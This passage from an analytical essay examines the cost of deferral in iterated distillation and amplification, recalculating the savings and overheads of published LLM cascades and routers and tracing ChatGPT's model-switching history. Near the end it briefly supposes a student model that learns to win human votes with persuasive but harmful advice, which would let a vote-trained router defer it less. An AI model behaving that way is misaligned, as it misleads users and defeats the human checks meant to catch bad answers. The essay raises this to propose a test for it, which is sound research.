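Cascades of more than two models hardly helped. For each score and benchmark, Bouchard compared cascades of up to three, four or five models with the best cascade of at most two, making 135 comparisons in all. In 118 of them the extra models did not improve average accuracy, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. One reason is that a longer cascade has more thresholds to set, so it can overfit the data used to choose them. But even when he chose the thresholds and tested on the same questions, a third model never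 added more than 0.9 points at any budget. With ordinary confidence scores, an IDA developer would probably gain little by placing a small tree of calls between the student and the full amplified system.

To find out why, Bouchard created artificial scores with an AUROC of 0.9 for each model's own answers. When the scores reflected only whether that model was right, adding a third model gained 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. He then mixed in the question's difficulty, measured by how many of the other seven models got it wrong. When he mixed in as much difficulty as he could while keeping each model's AUROC at 0.9, the third model's gains disappeared. Two-model cascades also did worse. On the mathematics problems, their average gain over random deferral fell from 2.9 points to −0.7, so using these scores was worse than picking questions at random.

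Real confidence scores were close to this on mathematics. One had an AUROC of 0.692 for the cheap model's answers and 0.686 for the expensive model's, and all seven beat random deferral by less than 0.4 points. On TriviaQA, where the scores were less informative about the expensive model's mistakes, they beat it by 2.3 to 3.2 points. Across all five benchmarks, their average AUROC for the cheap model's answers was between 0.63 and 0.80. The calibrated student's was 0.85, so real students would probably have to defer more than 26 per cent of questions in the earlier example.

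Training the score on the difference between the models, with token probabilities as input, raised the two-model gain by 0.3 to 0.6 points on mathematics, programming and a set of obscure factual questions. It made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks. All the results come from one pool of models and from questions with a single right answer. The step that used more compute was always one call to another model.

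### When the amplified system shares the student's mistakes

Deferring a question that both systems get wrong adds cost without reducing the error rate. Suppose the student's error rate is 8 per cent, and the selector spots all its mistakes but cannot tell which ones the amplified system would repeat. If the amplified system repeats a quarter of them, the student has to defer all 8 per cent to bring the error rate down to 2 per cent. At A = 50, this costs 5 units, compared with 4 if the amplified system repeated none. If it repeats half of them, no amount of deferral gets the error rate below 4 per cent.

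Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and do so more often if they are accurate or have features in common. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

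An amplified system made of copies of the student would repeat the student's mistakes if it simply asked the copies the same question again. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some wrong answers consistently on repeated attempts, and that some of these answers were the same for both companies' models. The overlap is tentative because it comes from only 46 difficult science questions, but it suggests that agreement between copies is poor evidence that an answer is right.

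Amplification, however, asks the copies different questions. A student may fail at 384 × 19 because the calculation is too long for a single call, but still get 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 right. A consultation corrects this kind of mistake even though every worker in it is the same student. It will not correct a falsehood that every copy has learned, supply a fact that none of them has learned, or split a question that cannot be divided. Bouchard's warning should therefore apply fully to mistakes of knowledge and much less to mistakes caused by answering too quickly. A person in the amplified system could catch some of the mistakes of knowledge, but each consultation would cost much more.

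Even when the parts are easier than the whole question, splitting it into too many can make a mistake more likely. Suppose a consultation splits a question into six parts, the student gets each part wrong 1 per cent of the time independently, and one wrong part spoils the result. The amplified system then fails about 6 per cent of the time. Deferring a question that the student has a 44 per cent risk of getting wrong reduces that risk by about 38 percentage points, while deferring one with a 10 per cent risk reduces it by only about 4. Deferring a question with a 1 per cent risk makes a mistake about six times as likely.

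Distillation also changes the mix of mistakes. A student that imitates the amplified system perfectly copies its errors, often with high confidence, so it will not defer those questions. Deferring them would not help anyway, because the amplified system would give the same wrong answers. Consultation is worthwhile for the mistakes the student makes when it fails to imitate the amplified system. A score trained to predict where the two systems' answers differ would target these mistakes directly, without needing the correct answers.

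Developers can use the same comparison to measure an upper limit on the share of consultations that fix a mistake. A consultation that returns the student's own answer cannot have fixed one. If 60 per cent of consultations do this, at most 40 per cent can have fixed a mistake. Cutting the error rate from 8 to 2 per cent then requires a deferral rate of at least 15 per cent, and at A = 50 the average question takes at least 8.5 units.

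## Reading the savings reported for cascades and routers

Papers on cascades and routers report savings of about 20 to 98 per cent, and most use the expensive model as the baseline. With that baseline, a system's overhead relative to its cheap model is (1 − saving) × A − 1, where A is the price ratio. The systems below cost from one and a half to nearly forty times as much as their cheap models.

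### The first results, 2023 and 2024

FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early cascade of commercial language models. A small trained model estimates the quality of each answer, and the cascade calls the next model if the estimate is too low. According to a review of this work by Elbakoury and colleagues, Chen and colleagues reported cost reductions of up to 98 per cent while matching the accuracy of the best single model. In a more detailed case study on one benchmark, HEADLINES, the cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy at 80 per cent lower cost.

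A cascade always pays for at least one call to its cheapest model, so it can save 98 per cent only if the expensive model costs at least 50 times as much. If the expensive model costs 100 times as much, a cascade that saves 98 per cent costs twice as much per question as the cheapest model alone, an overhead of 100 per cent. A cascade that saves 80 per cent costs ten times more than that, or 20 times as much as the cheapest model, an overhead of 1,900 per cent.

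Hybrid LLM (Ding and colleagues, 2024) is a router that predicts whether a small model's answer will be as good as a large model's. Elbakoury and colleagues quote its results when 40 per cent of questions go to the small model, a deferral rate of 60 per cent. Average quality did not fall with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, but it fell by 2.9 per cent when the router chose between the 13-billion model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by 10.3 per cent with a much weaker small model.

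If cost is proportional to size, the larger Llama model costs 1.9 times as much as the smaller one. The router then costs 18 per cent less than using only the larger model and 51 per cent more than using only the smaller one. A router that keeps 40 per cent of questions on the smaller model can never save more than 40 per cent, however expensive the larger model is.

In AutoMix (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), the cheap model checks its own answer before the system decides whether to escalate. This avoids training a separate judge, but running the model again for the check adds compute to every query.

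### RouteLLM and 95 per cent of GPT-4

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) describes routers trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. Each router estimates the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one on a given question, and sends the question to the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold. In the main tests, the strong model was GPT-4, at $24.70 per million tokens, and the weak one was Mixtral 8x7B, at $0.24, a price ratio of about 103.

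On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions graded by a language model, the best router trained only on the votes reached 95 per cent of GPT-4's score while sending 25.3 per cent of questions to GPT-4. If all the answers are equally long and the router costs nothing, the average question costs

0.747 × 1 + 0.253 × 103 = 26.8 units

GPT-4 alone would cost 103 units, so the saving is 74 per cent. But the system costs 27 times as much as Mixtral alone.

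Ong and colleagues added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 to the training data, at a cost of around $700. The best router then reached the same score while sending only 13.4 per cent of questions to GPT-4, just over half the previous share. Its cost falls to 14.7 units, a saving of 86 per cent, but is still about 15 times Mixtral's.

The 95 per cent figure makes the router seem closer to GPT-4 than it is. GPT-4 scored 9.3 and the router scored 8.8, recovering half of the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4. Mixtral alone must therefore have scored about 8.3, or 89 per cent of GPT-4's score. Recovering 80 per cent of the gap required sending 31.3 per cent of calls to GPT-4, which would cost 33 times as much as using Mixtral alone.

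Reporting accuracy as a percentage of the expensive system's score can be even more misleading when that system is very accurate. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a system that keeps 95 per cent of a 99 per cent accuracy gets 94.05 per cent of questions right, so its error rate is almost 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the expensive system.

The reported saving also depends on the baseline. Ong and colleagues list a cost saving of 3.66 times on MT Bench, and Elbakoury and colleagues repeat the figure in their results table. This saving is relative to a router that picks questions at random and must send 49 per cent of them to GPT-4 to match the best router's score. The best router is about seven times cheaper than using GPT-4 for every question, but its answers are worse.

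The results were weaker on two other benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Routers trained only on the votes did about as well as a random router. After Ong and colleagues added more training data, the best routers recovered half the gap with 35 per cent of calls on MMLU and 34 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 50 per cent for the random router. At the same prices, these systems would cost about 37 and 35 times as much as Mixtral.

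The router's own cost also needs to be expressed relative to a Mixtral call. Ong and colleagues say their most expensive router adds at most 0.4 per cent to the cost of a GPT-4 answer. At a price ratio of 103, that is up to 40 per cent of the cost of a Mixtral call, four times the 10 per cent overhead that Christiano thought acceptable. The router with the best MT Bench results costs about a twelfth as much to run, or roughly 3 per cent of the cost of a Mixtral call.

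The routers also worked for other pairs of models without retraining. To recover 80 per cent of the gap on MT Bench, the best router sent 36 per cent of questions to Claude 3 Opus instead of Claude 3 Sonnet, and 29 per cent to the larger of two Llama 3.1 models. These rates are close to the 31 per cent for GPT-4 and Mixtral. However, similar deferral rates can produce very different overheads when the price ratio between the models differs. If the stronger model cost only five times as much as the weaker one, deferring 36 per cent of questions would add 144 per cent to the cost of using the weaker model alone.

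### How the setting changes the saving

Later work makes comparison easier by testing many methods on the same models and questions. LLMRouterBench (Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared set of these, and *RLCascadeRouter* uses the part that measures both accuracy and cost, which covers ten benchmarks and 13 models. At each step, its router either returns the latest answer or calls another model, up to a limit of three calls. The researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward that weighs accuracy against cost, and trained a separate version of the router for each of 21 weightings.

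In the paper's most striking result, the router averaged 67.29 per cent across the benchmarks, 2.17 points more than GPT-5, and cost 31.6 per cent less. Running GPT-5 on every test question cost 124.81 in the paper's units, while the router cost 85.41. The router also cost about 12 times as much as running Qwen3-235B alone, which cost 6.98 and averaged 54.70 per cent.

Other settings of the same method give very different results. One version averaged 59.11 per cent accuracy at a cost of 10.64. It was 91 per cent cheaper than GPT-5 but 6 points less accurate, and it cost 52 per cent more than Qwen3-235B. The version trained for accuracy alone averaged 68.81 per cent and cost 180.22, or 44 per cent more than GPT-5.

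Additional accuracy quickly becomes expensive. The first 4.4 points above Qwen3-235B's score cost about 0.8 units each, while the last 1.5 points, from 67.29 to 68.81 per cent, cost about 62 units each. An IDA developer may face a similar curve, where consulting the amplified system a little is cheap but matching it on everything costs more than customers will pay.

The older methods saved almost nothing in the main comparison, where the new router was set to maximize accuracy alone. FrugalGPT scored 1.2 points higher than GPT-5 at almost the same cost. Hybrid LLM, choosing between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, matched GPT-5's score exactly on all ten benchmarks at almost exactly the same cost, so it probably sent nearly every query to GPT-5. These results show that a published saving cannot be treated as a property of the method, though they do not refute the original results, which came from other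 models and settings.

The new router's numbers also warrant caution. The router's input includes a label naming each question's benchmark, which users' questions would not have. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, move in steps of 5.56 points, which suggests a test set of only 18 problems. Since each benchmark counts equally in the overall average, one more correct AIME answer would raise that average by more than half a point.

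Part of the router's accuracy comes from combining models with different strengths. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, GPT-5 solved 16 per cent of problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 36 per cent. The accuracy-only version of the router also solved 36 per cent, and this 20-point lead over GPT-5 accounts for about half of its average gain over that model. An amplified system made of copies of the student has no model with different strengths to draw on.

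### Cost per token or cost per question

*Cluster, Route, Escalate* measures cost by the time models take on the operator's own graphics processors, with up to 32 questions running at once, rather than by API prices. Its router groups similar questions into clusters and assigns a model to each cluster. A small classifier then checks the answers from the cheaper models and passes the ones it rejects to the strongest model in use.

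The AIME results are the most encouraging for a scheme like IDA. The smaller model, VibeThinker-1.5B, solved 73.8 per cent of the problems in an average of 188 seconds each, and the larger one, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, solved 84.9 per cent in 667 seconds. The router solved 85.1 per cent in 363 seconds, which is 46 per cent less time than the larger model took. It could match the larger model's accuracy with only 93 per cent more time than the smaller model took because the larger model was only about 3.5 times as slow as the smaller one.

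The classifier escalated only 4.2 per cent of these problems, but the router also sends whole clusters straight to the expensive model, so the full deferral rate is higher. At a full rate of 4.2 per cent, the overhead would be about 15 per cent, not 93. The paper does not report the total share of problems that reached the expensive model.

On TeleMath, a set of mathematical problems from telecommunications, the router matched Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy (67.4 per cent compared with 67.3) at a 26 per cent lower cost per token. However, the researchers timed the router on each cluster separately and Qwen on the whole test set at once, and models ran faster on the smaller workloads. When they timed both the same way, the saving shrank to between 7 and 12 per cent.

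Even this saving disappears when measured per question, because the router assigned one cluster to a model that was cheap per token but wrote very long answers. With equal timing, the router took 12 to 16 per cent longer per question than Qwen alone. The choice of unit also changes the router's overhead relative to Gemma4-E2B, the cheapest model, from 165 per cent per token to about 1,250 per cent per question. Time per question is the more relevant measure for IDA because its price ratio compares whole answers.

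One of the other models, Gemma4-26B without extended reasoning, got 66.3 per cent of the TeleMath problems right in 36 seconds each, compared with 194 seconds for the router. The difference in accuracy between the two was not statistically significant. This result is not universal, since Bouchard's two-model cascades beat the best single model on the same budget. But it shows that a router can look efficient compared with the model it escalates to and still be a worse choice than a faster single model. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* itself concludes that an operator may prefer a single model if one is accurate and cheap enough.

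The researchers also rebuilt Hybrid LLM for TeleMath, and here the deferral rate is known. One configuration sent 54 per cent of problems to Qwen3-30B-Thinking and the rest to Gemma4-E2B. It took 30 per cent less time per question than Qwen alone but was 10.5 points less accurate. At the average price ratio of about 15, the cost formula gives 8.5 units per question. The measured cost was 10.4 units, probably because the problems sent to Qwen needed longer answers than average.

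### What checking adds to the bill

The title of the paper by Elbakoury and colleagues promises an order-of-magnitude reduction in cost. The tenfold figure comes from a hypothetical service with three models, for which they assumed both the prices and the share of questions each model could answer. Sending all two million monthly questions to the best model would cost $30,000. A cascade with simple automatic checks, in which 10 per cent of questions go beyond the smallest model and 2 per cent reach the best one, would cost $3,066. This is 9.8 times cheaper than using only the best model and 156 per cent more expensive than using only the smallest, which would cost $1,200.

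If the mid-priced model has to judge the answers instead, the bill rises to $16,200. The cascade escalates the same questions, but the cost reduction shrinks from 9.8-fold to 1.9-fold and the overhead grows from 156 to 1,250 per cent. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that the reduction would fall below fivefold if each check cost more than about $0.0014, which is a little more than the price of two answers from the smallest model.

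They measured a smaller saving. In the experiment described earlier, with GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on GSM8K, the cascade was 2.19 times cheaper than Sol and about equally accurate. The paper does not state the deferral rate, but it can be calculated from the accuracy figures. Sol answered 97.88 per cent of all questions correctly, but only 94.12 per cent of those that the cascade deferred, a difference of 3.76 points. Assuming the higher accuracy for the deferred questions overestimates the cascade's accuracy by 0.97 points, so the deferral rate must have been 0.97/3.76, or about 26 per cent.

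Leaving out the confidence checks raises the apparent cost reduction to 2.70 times, and leaving out Luna's discarded answers as well raises it to about 2.89 times. The gap between these figures implies that a Luna answer cost about 9 per cent as much as a Sol answer, a price ratio of about 11. The cascade therefore cost roughly five times as much as Luna alone, and each confidence check cost almost as much as a Luna answer.

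A check can also be expensive but unreliable. In a follow-up test with small models, one paid checker accepted answers that were wrong 81 per cent of the time, although the scoring also counted some badly formatted answers as wrong. A simple program that compared answers with the source text accepted only 27 per cent of first answers, but all of those were right. A cascade that used a check of this kind was almost 10 points more accurate than the largest model alone and cost 12 per cent more. In another follow-up, a trained router got 96.28 per cent of 2,500 new mathematics questions right, while random choice at the same cost got 96.32 per cent.

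Signals that need no training sometimes do as well as trained ones. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* reports 83.1 per cent accuracy on AIME when a trained classifier chooses which answers to escalate, compared with 77 per cent when the same number are chosen at random. Escalating the longest answers gave 84.1 per cent without a classifier. This would not work everywhere, since answer length carried almost no information on short multiple-choice questions.

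Agreement-based cascades need several answers from the cheap model to decide whether to escalate a question. Mixture-of-Thoughts (Yue and colleagues, 2024), which *RLCascadeRouter* describes, has the cheap model reason through each question repeatedly and checks whether its answers are consistent. With three attempts, the gate cost is 2 units, so the overhead is 200 per cent before any question goes to the expensive model.

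The gate's cost matters less when consultations are very expensive. At equal accuracy, a gate that costs g more units reduces the total cost if it lowers the deferral rate by more than g/A. To break even, two extra attempts must lower the rate by 10 percentage points at A = 20, but by only 0.2 points at A = 1,000. A judge that costs 10 units would eliminate the savings of an ordinary cascade, but it could be well worth using in an amplified system if it avoided one consultation per hundred questions.

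Semantic methods compare questions instead of answers. A semantic router finds labelled examples close in meaning to the new question. This works well for recognising a topic, but Elbakoury and colleagues point out that questions on the same topic can differ in difficulty, since a question about a bill may need a simple lookup or involve a complicated dispute.

A semantic cache returns the stored answer to a similar earlier question. In IDA, it could let many users share one consultation, but their questions would have to be equivalent, not just similar. In a deliberately difficult test with a very strict similarity threshold, all 22 answers that the cache returned were wrong, because the questions were nearly identical but the facts behind them had changed. A cached consultation would do harm in cases like these, where questions look alike but have different answers.

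### The savings side by side

The table below shows each system's savings relative to its expensive model and its overhead relative to its cheap one. In the rows for *RLCascadeRouter*, the cheap model is Qwen3-235B. Costs are per question for AIME and TeleMath, and per token for TeleQnA, a set of multiple-choice questions about telecommunications.

| System and test | Price ratio | Deferral rate | Quality compared with the expensive model | Saving | Overhead |
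|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid LLM, two Llama 2 models | 1.9 (estimated from size) | 60% | No drop | 18% | 51% |
| Ong and colleagues, MT Bench, votes only | 103 | 25% | 95% of the score | 74% | 2,580% |
| Ong and colleagues, MT Bench, more training data | 103 | 13% | 95% of the score | 86% | 1,370% |
| *RLCascadeRouter*, low-cost setting | 18 | Not reported | 6.0 points lower | 91% | 52% |
| *RLCascadeRouter*, middle setting | 18 | Not reported | 2.2 points higher | 32% | 1,120% |
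| *RLCascadeRouter*, accuracy only | 18 | Not reported | 3.7 points higher | None (costs 44% more) | 2,480% |
| *Cluster, Route, Escalate*, AIME | 3.5 | 4% after an answer, total not reported | Equal | 46% | 93% |
| *Cluster, Route, Escalate*, TeleQnA | 3.6 | 21% after an answer, total not reported | 1.5 points lower | 20% | 187% |
| *Cluster, Route, Escalate*, TeleMath | 15 | 8% after an answer, total not reported | Equal | 9% (none with equal timing) | 1,250% |
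| Hybrid LLM rebuilt for TeleMath | 15 | 54% | 10.5 points lower | 30% | 940% |
| Elbakoury and colleagues, GSM8K | 11 (inferred) | 26% (inferred) | Equal | 54% | About 400% |
| Elbakoury and colleagues, hypothetical cascade | 25 | 10% | Not tested | 90% | 156% |

Only three of the overheads are below 100 per cent, and none is close to 10 per cent. Two of the three come from pairs of models with similar prices, and the third comes from a router that lost 6 points of accuracy. Ong and colleagues' second router saves 86 per cent with an overhead of 1,370 per cent, while the AIME router saves only 46 per cent with an overhead of 93 per cent.

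A system with a high overhead can still be worth buying. On TeleMath, the cheapest model solved only 34 per cent of the problems, so it was not a realistic alternative for anyone who needed correct answers.

### From a larger model to a tree of calls

Almost all of these cascades escalate to a larger or more capable model whose answers each cost at most about 100 times as much as the cheap model's. A consultation, however, could cost thousands of times as much as a student call. If it cost 1,000 times as much (A = 1,000), a system with the 13.4 per cent deferral rate from MT Bench would cost 135 times as much as the student alone.

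At the same price ratio, a system with 100 per cent overhead can correct at most 0.1 percentage points of error, even with perfect selection. By comparison, the AIME router improved on its cheap model by 11 points and the TeleMath router by 33.

The best deferral threshold depends on the price of a consultation, so the rates in the table would not be the right ones for IDA anyway. A curve showing how quality rises with the deferral rate would be more useful to carry over. Ong and colleagues give two points on such a curve. Their best router recovers half the gap at a deferral rate of 13.4 per cent and 80 per cent of it at 31.3 per cent. A developer could apply the price of a consultation to each point to see which are affordable, provided the curve is similar for the student and its questions.

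Distillation might let a well-trained IDA student defer far less often than the cheap models in these pairs. The student trains on the amplified system's own answers, while the models in most of the pairs were developed separately. Hybrid LLM lost no quality when its two models were close in ability, and Nie and colleagues' small models deferred less as they learned from the large one. But each round of IDA also aims at harder questions, which could again widen the gap in ability between the student and the amplified system.

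BEST-Route (Ding and colleagues, 2025) is slightly closer to amplification because it chooses how many answers to draw from a model as well as which model to call. However, its calls all attempt the same question rather than parts of it. Elbakoury and colleagues quote a cost reduction of up to 60 per cent for BEST-Route with a 0.8 per cent drop in quality, but the figure does not appear to include the cost of the model that picks the best answer.

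Average quality can also hide serious failures. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right on 99 per cent of questions but wrong on every question about dangerous combinations of medicines. If the target is 99 per cent of the expensive model's quality and that model never errs, a router could meet the target while sending every question to the cheap model. They recommend setting a separate minimum quality for each important group of questions, or always sending certain groups to the strongest model.

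Such a rule is simple but expensive when A is high. If the protected group makes up 1 per cent of traffic and A = 1,000, consultations for that group alone add 10 units to the average cost of a question. The expensive system should also be tested on the questions it will receive, because an amplified system, like Sol, may do worse on deferred questions than it does on average.

None of these studies tests whether a cascade preserves alignment. They measure correct answers, completed tasks, or which answer a person or a language model prefers. The method in *Cluster, Route, Escalate* needs training questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong, but IDA is meant for questions where such marking is difficult. Human votes are not a full substitute, because a student that had learned to please voters with persuasive but harmful advice would win more comparisons. A router trained on those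 votes would defer the student's answers less often, which would lower the running cost while the advice got worse.

A direct test could start with a student that has a known flaw, such as giving biased advice on one subject, and an amplified system without it. Researchers would then measure how many of the affected questions the gate defers to the amplified system, and at what overall deferral rate. From this they could estimate the cost of catching that flaw, which the savings in the table do not provide.

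## Checking whether the deferral rate will hold

The deferral rate at launch depends on the student, the users and the budget at that time, and all of these change. A better student lowers the rate, and harder questions raise it. A developer can also lower it at any time to save money, without improving the student, so a low rate is a good sign only if the student answers well enough to justify it.

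### Why the rate might fall, and why it might stop falling

The next student can train on the questions that the last one deferred. If it learns to answer half of them, its deferral rate on the same traffic halves. Evans and colleagues suggest using active learning during training, which means automatically selecting the problems that teach the model most. A log of deferred questions already provides such a selection. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the deferral rate fell in this way, though much further on film reviews than on fact-checking.

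But distillation is unlikely to be perfect, as Evans and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed deferral, so some questions may always need the slow process. Evans and colleagues also expected developers to apply machine learning to more tasks that take people a long time, such as mathematics, science and business strategy. Users will also try harder questions once they get good answers to simple ones.

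A simple formula combines these effects. Let f be the share of previously deferred questions that the new student can answer itself. Let u be the share of traffic made up of new, harder questions, which the student defers at the rate dₕ. The next deferral rate is then

d(next) = (1 − u)(1 − f)d + u × dₕ

In the table below, the student starts with a deferral rate of 10 per cent and in each round learns half of what it can learn. In the second row, no single call can answer 2 per cent of all questions. In the third row, a tenth of the questions in each round are new and harder, and the student at first defers 40 per cent of them.

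| Scenario | Launch | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Long run | Long-run overhead at A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, all learnable | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Same questions, some never learnable | 10% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 200% |
| Harder questions keep arriving | 10% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 730% |

Only the first scenario meets Christiano's standard of a shrinking share of costs, unless consultations also get cheaper relative to student calls. In the third scenario, the student learns just as fast as in the first, but the deferral rate barely changes after the first round, so a flat rate is weak evidence that distillation has stopped working.

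### How much of a search one network can absorb

Go allows an unusually clean comparison because the same network can play with or without a slow tree search. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, chose each move with a search that called a neural network many times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the game's winner, which amounts to amplification followed by distillation.

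After 40 days of training and 29 million games against itself, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone, choosing each move in a single call, had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games. If the scale holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

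The search had five seconds per move. In some of its earlier training games, the program ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that rate it could run up to 20,000 in five seconds, but the larger network used in the final tests was probably slower. Each simulation takes roughly one network call, so choosing a move by search took somewhere around 10,000 times as much compute as calling the network once.

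Still, the network had learned a great deal. Its rating was within 100 points of that of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 program that beat the European champion Fan Hui using a search spread over 176 graphics processors. A single call to the network could nearly match what had required a whole search two years earlier. This result supports both sides of the argument. A customer satisfied with the 2015 standard would have had little reason to run a search. But the network was still far behind the current search, because the search improved along with the network it called.

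The Elo gap is not enough to work out the required deferral rate. A game can take over a hundred moves from each player, and one bad move can lose it, so the search might have changed only a few moves per game and still won almost every time. In that case, a perfect selector might have needed to search on only 5 per cent of moves, while a poor one would have had to search on most of them.

The evidence for language models is less direct. In *AgentArk*, discussed earlier, the smallest student stopped benefiting from additional teachers, which suggests a limit on capacity. But fast models in commercial products keep improving. Android Authority's *ChatGPT's default model is now more direct, more clear, and less wrong* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, produced 52.5 per cent fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes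 questions, and 37.3 per cent fewer inaccurate responses in another test.

If a student's error rate fell by 52.5 per cent, from 8 to 3.8 per cent, and the target remained 2 per cent, the lowest possible deferral rate would fall from 6 to 1.8 per cent. But rivals improve too, and if customers came to expect an error rate of 1 per cent, the lowest possible deferral rate would be 2.8 per cent. OpenAI's figures are self-reported, and they don't show whether the improvement came from distilling a slower model.

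Even a capable student has to recognise which questions need more work. Evans and colleagues list mixed early results. In one study, recurrent networks, an older design that processes input step by step, did about as well with a fixed number of steps as when they controlled when to stop. In another study, a transformer, the design behind today's language models, did better on reasoning puzzles when it could vary how much computation it used.

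### Automatic switching in ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement in ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. The GPT-5 release added a router that switches to deeper reasoning when a question needs it (Fortune, 2025). *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the fast model as one that "answers most questions", with a reasoning model for harder ones.

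The closest published figures to a deferral rate come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1 per cent to 7 per cent, and the share of subscribers to the paid Plus plan from 7 to 24 per cent.

These are shares of users, and the share of questions could be very different. Suppose every free user sent ten messages a day. Reasoning models would have handled 0.7 per cent of all messages if the 7 per cent who used them sent them one message a day each, and 7 per cent if they sent them all ten.

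Most of the increase must still have come from the new product design, because people's questions can hardly have become several times harder in such a short time. Users previously had to choose a reasoning model from a menu, and Willison took the old figures as a sign of how few did. Altman's numbers don't separate automatic switches from deliberate choices, but they suggest that a deferral rate depends heavily on whether the user or the system has to make the decision.

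OpenAI kept changing the arrangement. It soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. In September 2025 it began testing a temporary, per-message switch based on stakes. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025) that messages on sensitive and emotional topics might go to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them. This is close to the rule that a student should defer when a mistake would be serious, even if the student is fairly confident.

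In December, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, who now got the fast model by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost. The Decoder also pointed to delay, since reasoning models often take several minutes and most people do not want to wait. OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that cuts the reasoning short. The rate of automatic deferral for reasoning fell to zero for hundreds of millions of people because of a business decision, regardless of which questions the fast model could answer.

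Usage limits have a similar effect. The fast model takes over when people use up their allowance for heavier models, which happens especially often on the free plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Whether a hard question gets careful treatment then depends on how many questions the user has already asked.

In March 2026, OpenAI kept automatic switching on paid plans but moved it into a settings menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). The setting was on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT facilite enfin le choix du bon modèle* described it as on by default. Megaobzor's *Бесплатным пользователям дадут безлимит на GPT-5.6 Luna* later reported that free and Go users would get a Think button to set how long the model works on a request. Few people may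 use such fine control. TheWinCentral, a small technology site, reported that OpenAI had dropped its lightest thinking level, which fewer than 1 per cent of paid subscribers had used.

Deferral has also spread to speech. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Voice could call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or to reason through harder questions. The need to reply at conversational speed is a good reason for a voice model to defer some of its work, however capable it becomes.

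The history of ChatGPT suggests that there is demand for automatic deferral, but that the deferral rate IDA depends on may not be stable. OpenAI evidently considered automatic deferral worth keeping for customers who paid more, but withdrew it from those who paid little or nothing. Its slow mode was also a single model thinking for longer, which probably cost far less than consulting a large tree of calls or a person, as IDA would.

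### When a provider gains by deferring less

Mahmood's paper explains why a provider may want less deferral than its users do. It models a game between a user with a task and a provider that has a standard model and a reasoning model. Each attempt by model i succeeds with probability pᵢ, costs the provider cᵢ and delays the user by tᵢ. Success is worth V to the user. After a failure, the user can ask again or give up, and giving up costs the provider P in expected future revenue. The provider first chooses which model to start with and the probability that a failed task moves to the reasoning model. The user then decides whether to keep asking after a failure.

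An attempt is worth the user's time if Vpᵢ is greater than tᵢ. If this holds for both models, the user keeps asking until an attempt succeeds. The provider then minimises its cost by choosing the model with the lower c/p, which is the average cost of a solved task.

Suppose a student solves 20 per cent of certain hard tasks on each attempt and costs 1 unit per attempt, while an amplified system solves 90 per cent and costs 100 units. A solved task costs an average of 5 units with the student and 111 with the amplified system, so the provider never defers. If each attempt takes the student 1 minute and the amplified system 3, the user spends an average of 5 minutes per solved task with the student, compared with 3.3 with the amplified system. At these prices, the provider prefers the student as long as it succeeds on more than 0.9 per cent of attempts.

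This example assumes that a solution is worth more than 5 minutes of the user's time. If it is worth only 4 minutes, a student attempt has an expected value of 0.8 minutes but takes 1 minute, so the user gives up after the first failure unless the chance of escalation is high enough. By Mahmood's formula, that chance must be at least 23 per cent. If the provider loses less than about 69 units when the user leaves, it does better to let the user go, and the deferral rate is zero. If it loses more, it escalates exactly 23 per cent of failures, and 48 per cent of tasks eventually reach the amplified system. The deferral rate can therefore change with the provider's loss from a departing user, even if the student and the tasks stay the same.

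A provider can also save money by making its service slower. Mahmood assumes a fixed subscription price, so each repeated attempt costs the provider money and brings in no revenue. In the first example, where a solved task costs 5 units, suppose that abandonment costs the provider only 2. If the provider slows both models until retrying is no longer worthwhile, the user tries once and leaves, and the average cost falls to 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 units. Mahmood suggests that users can counter this by cancelling their subscriptions or choosing the model themselves, and that providers could offer guarantees.

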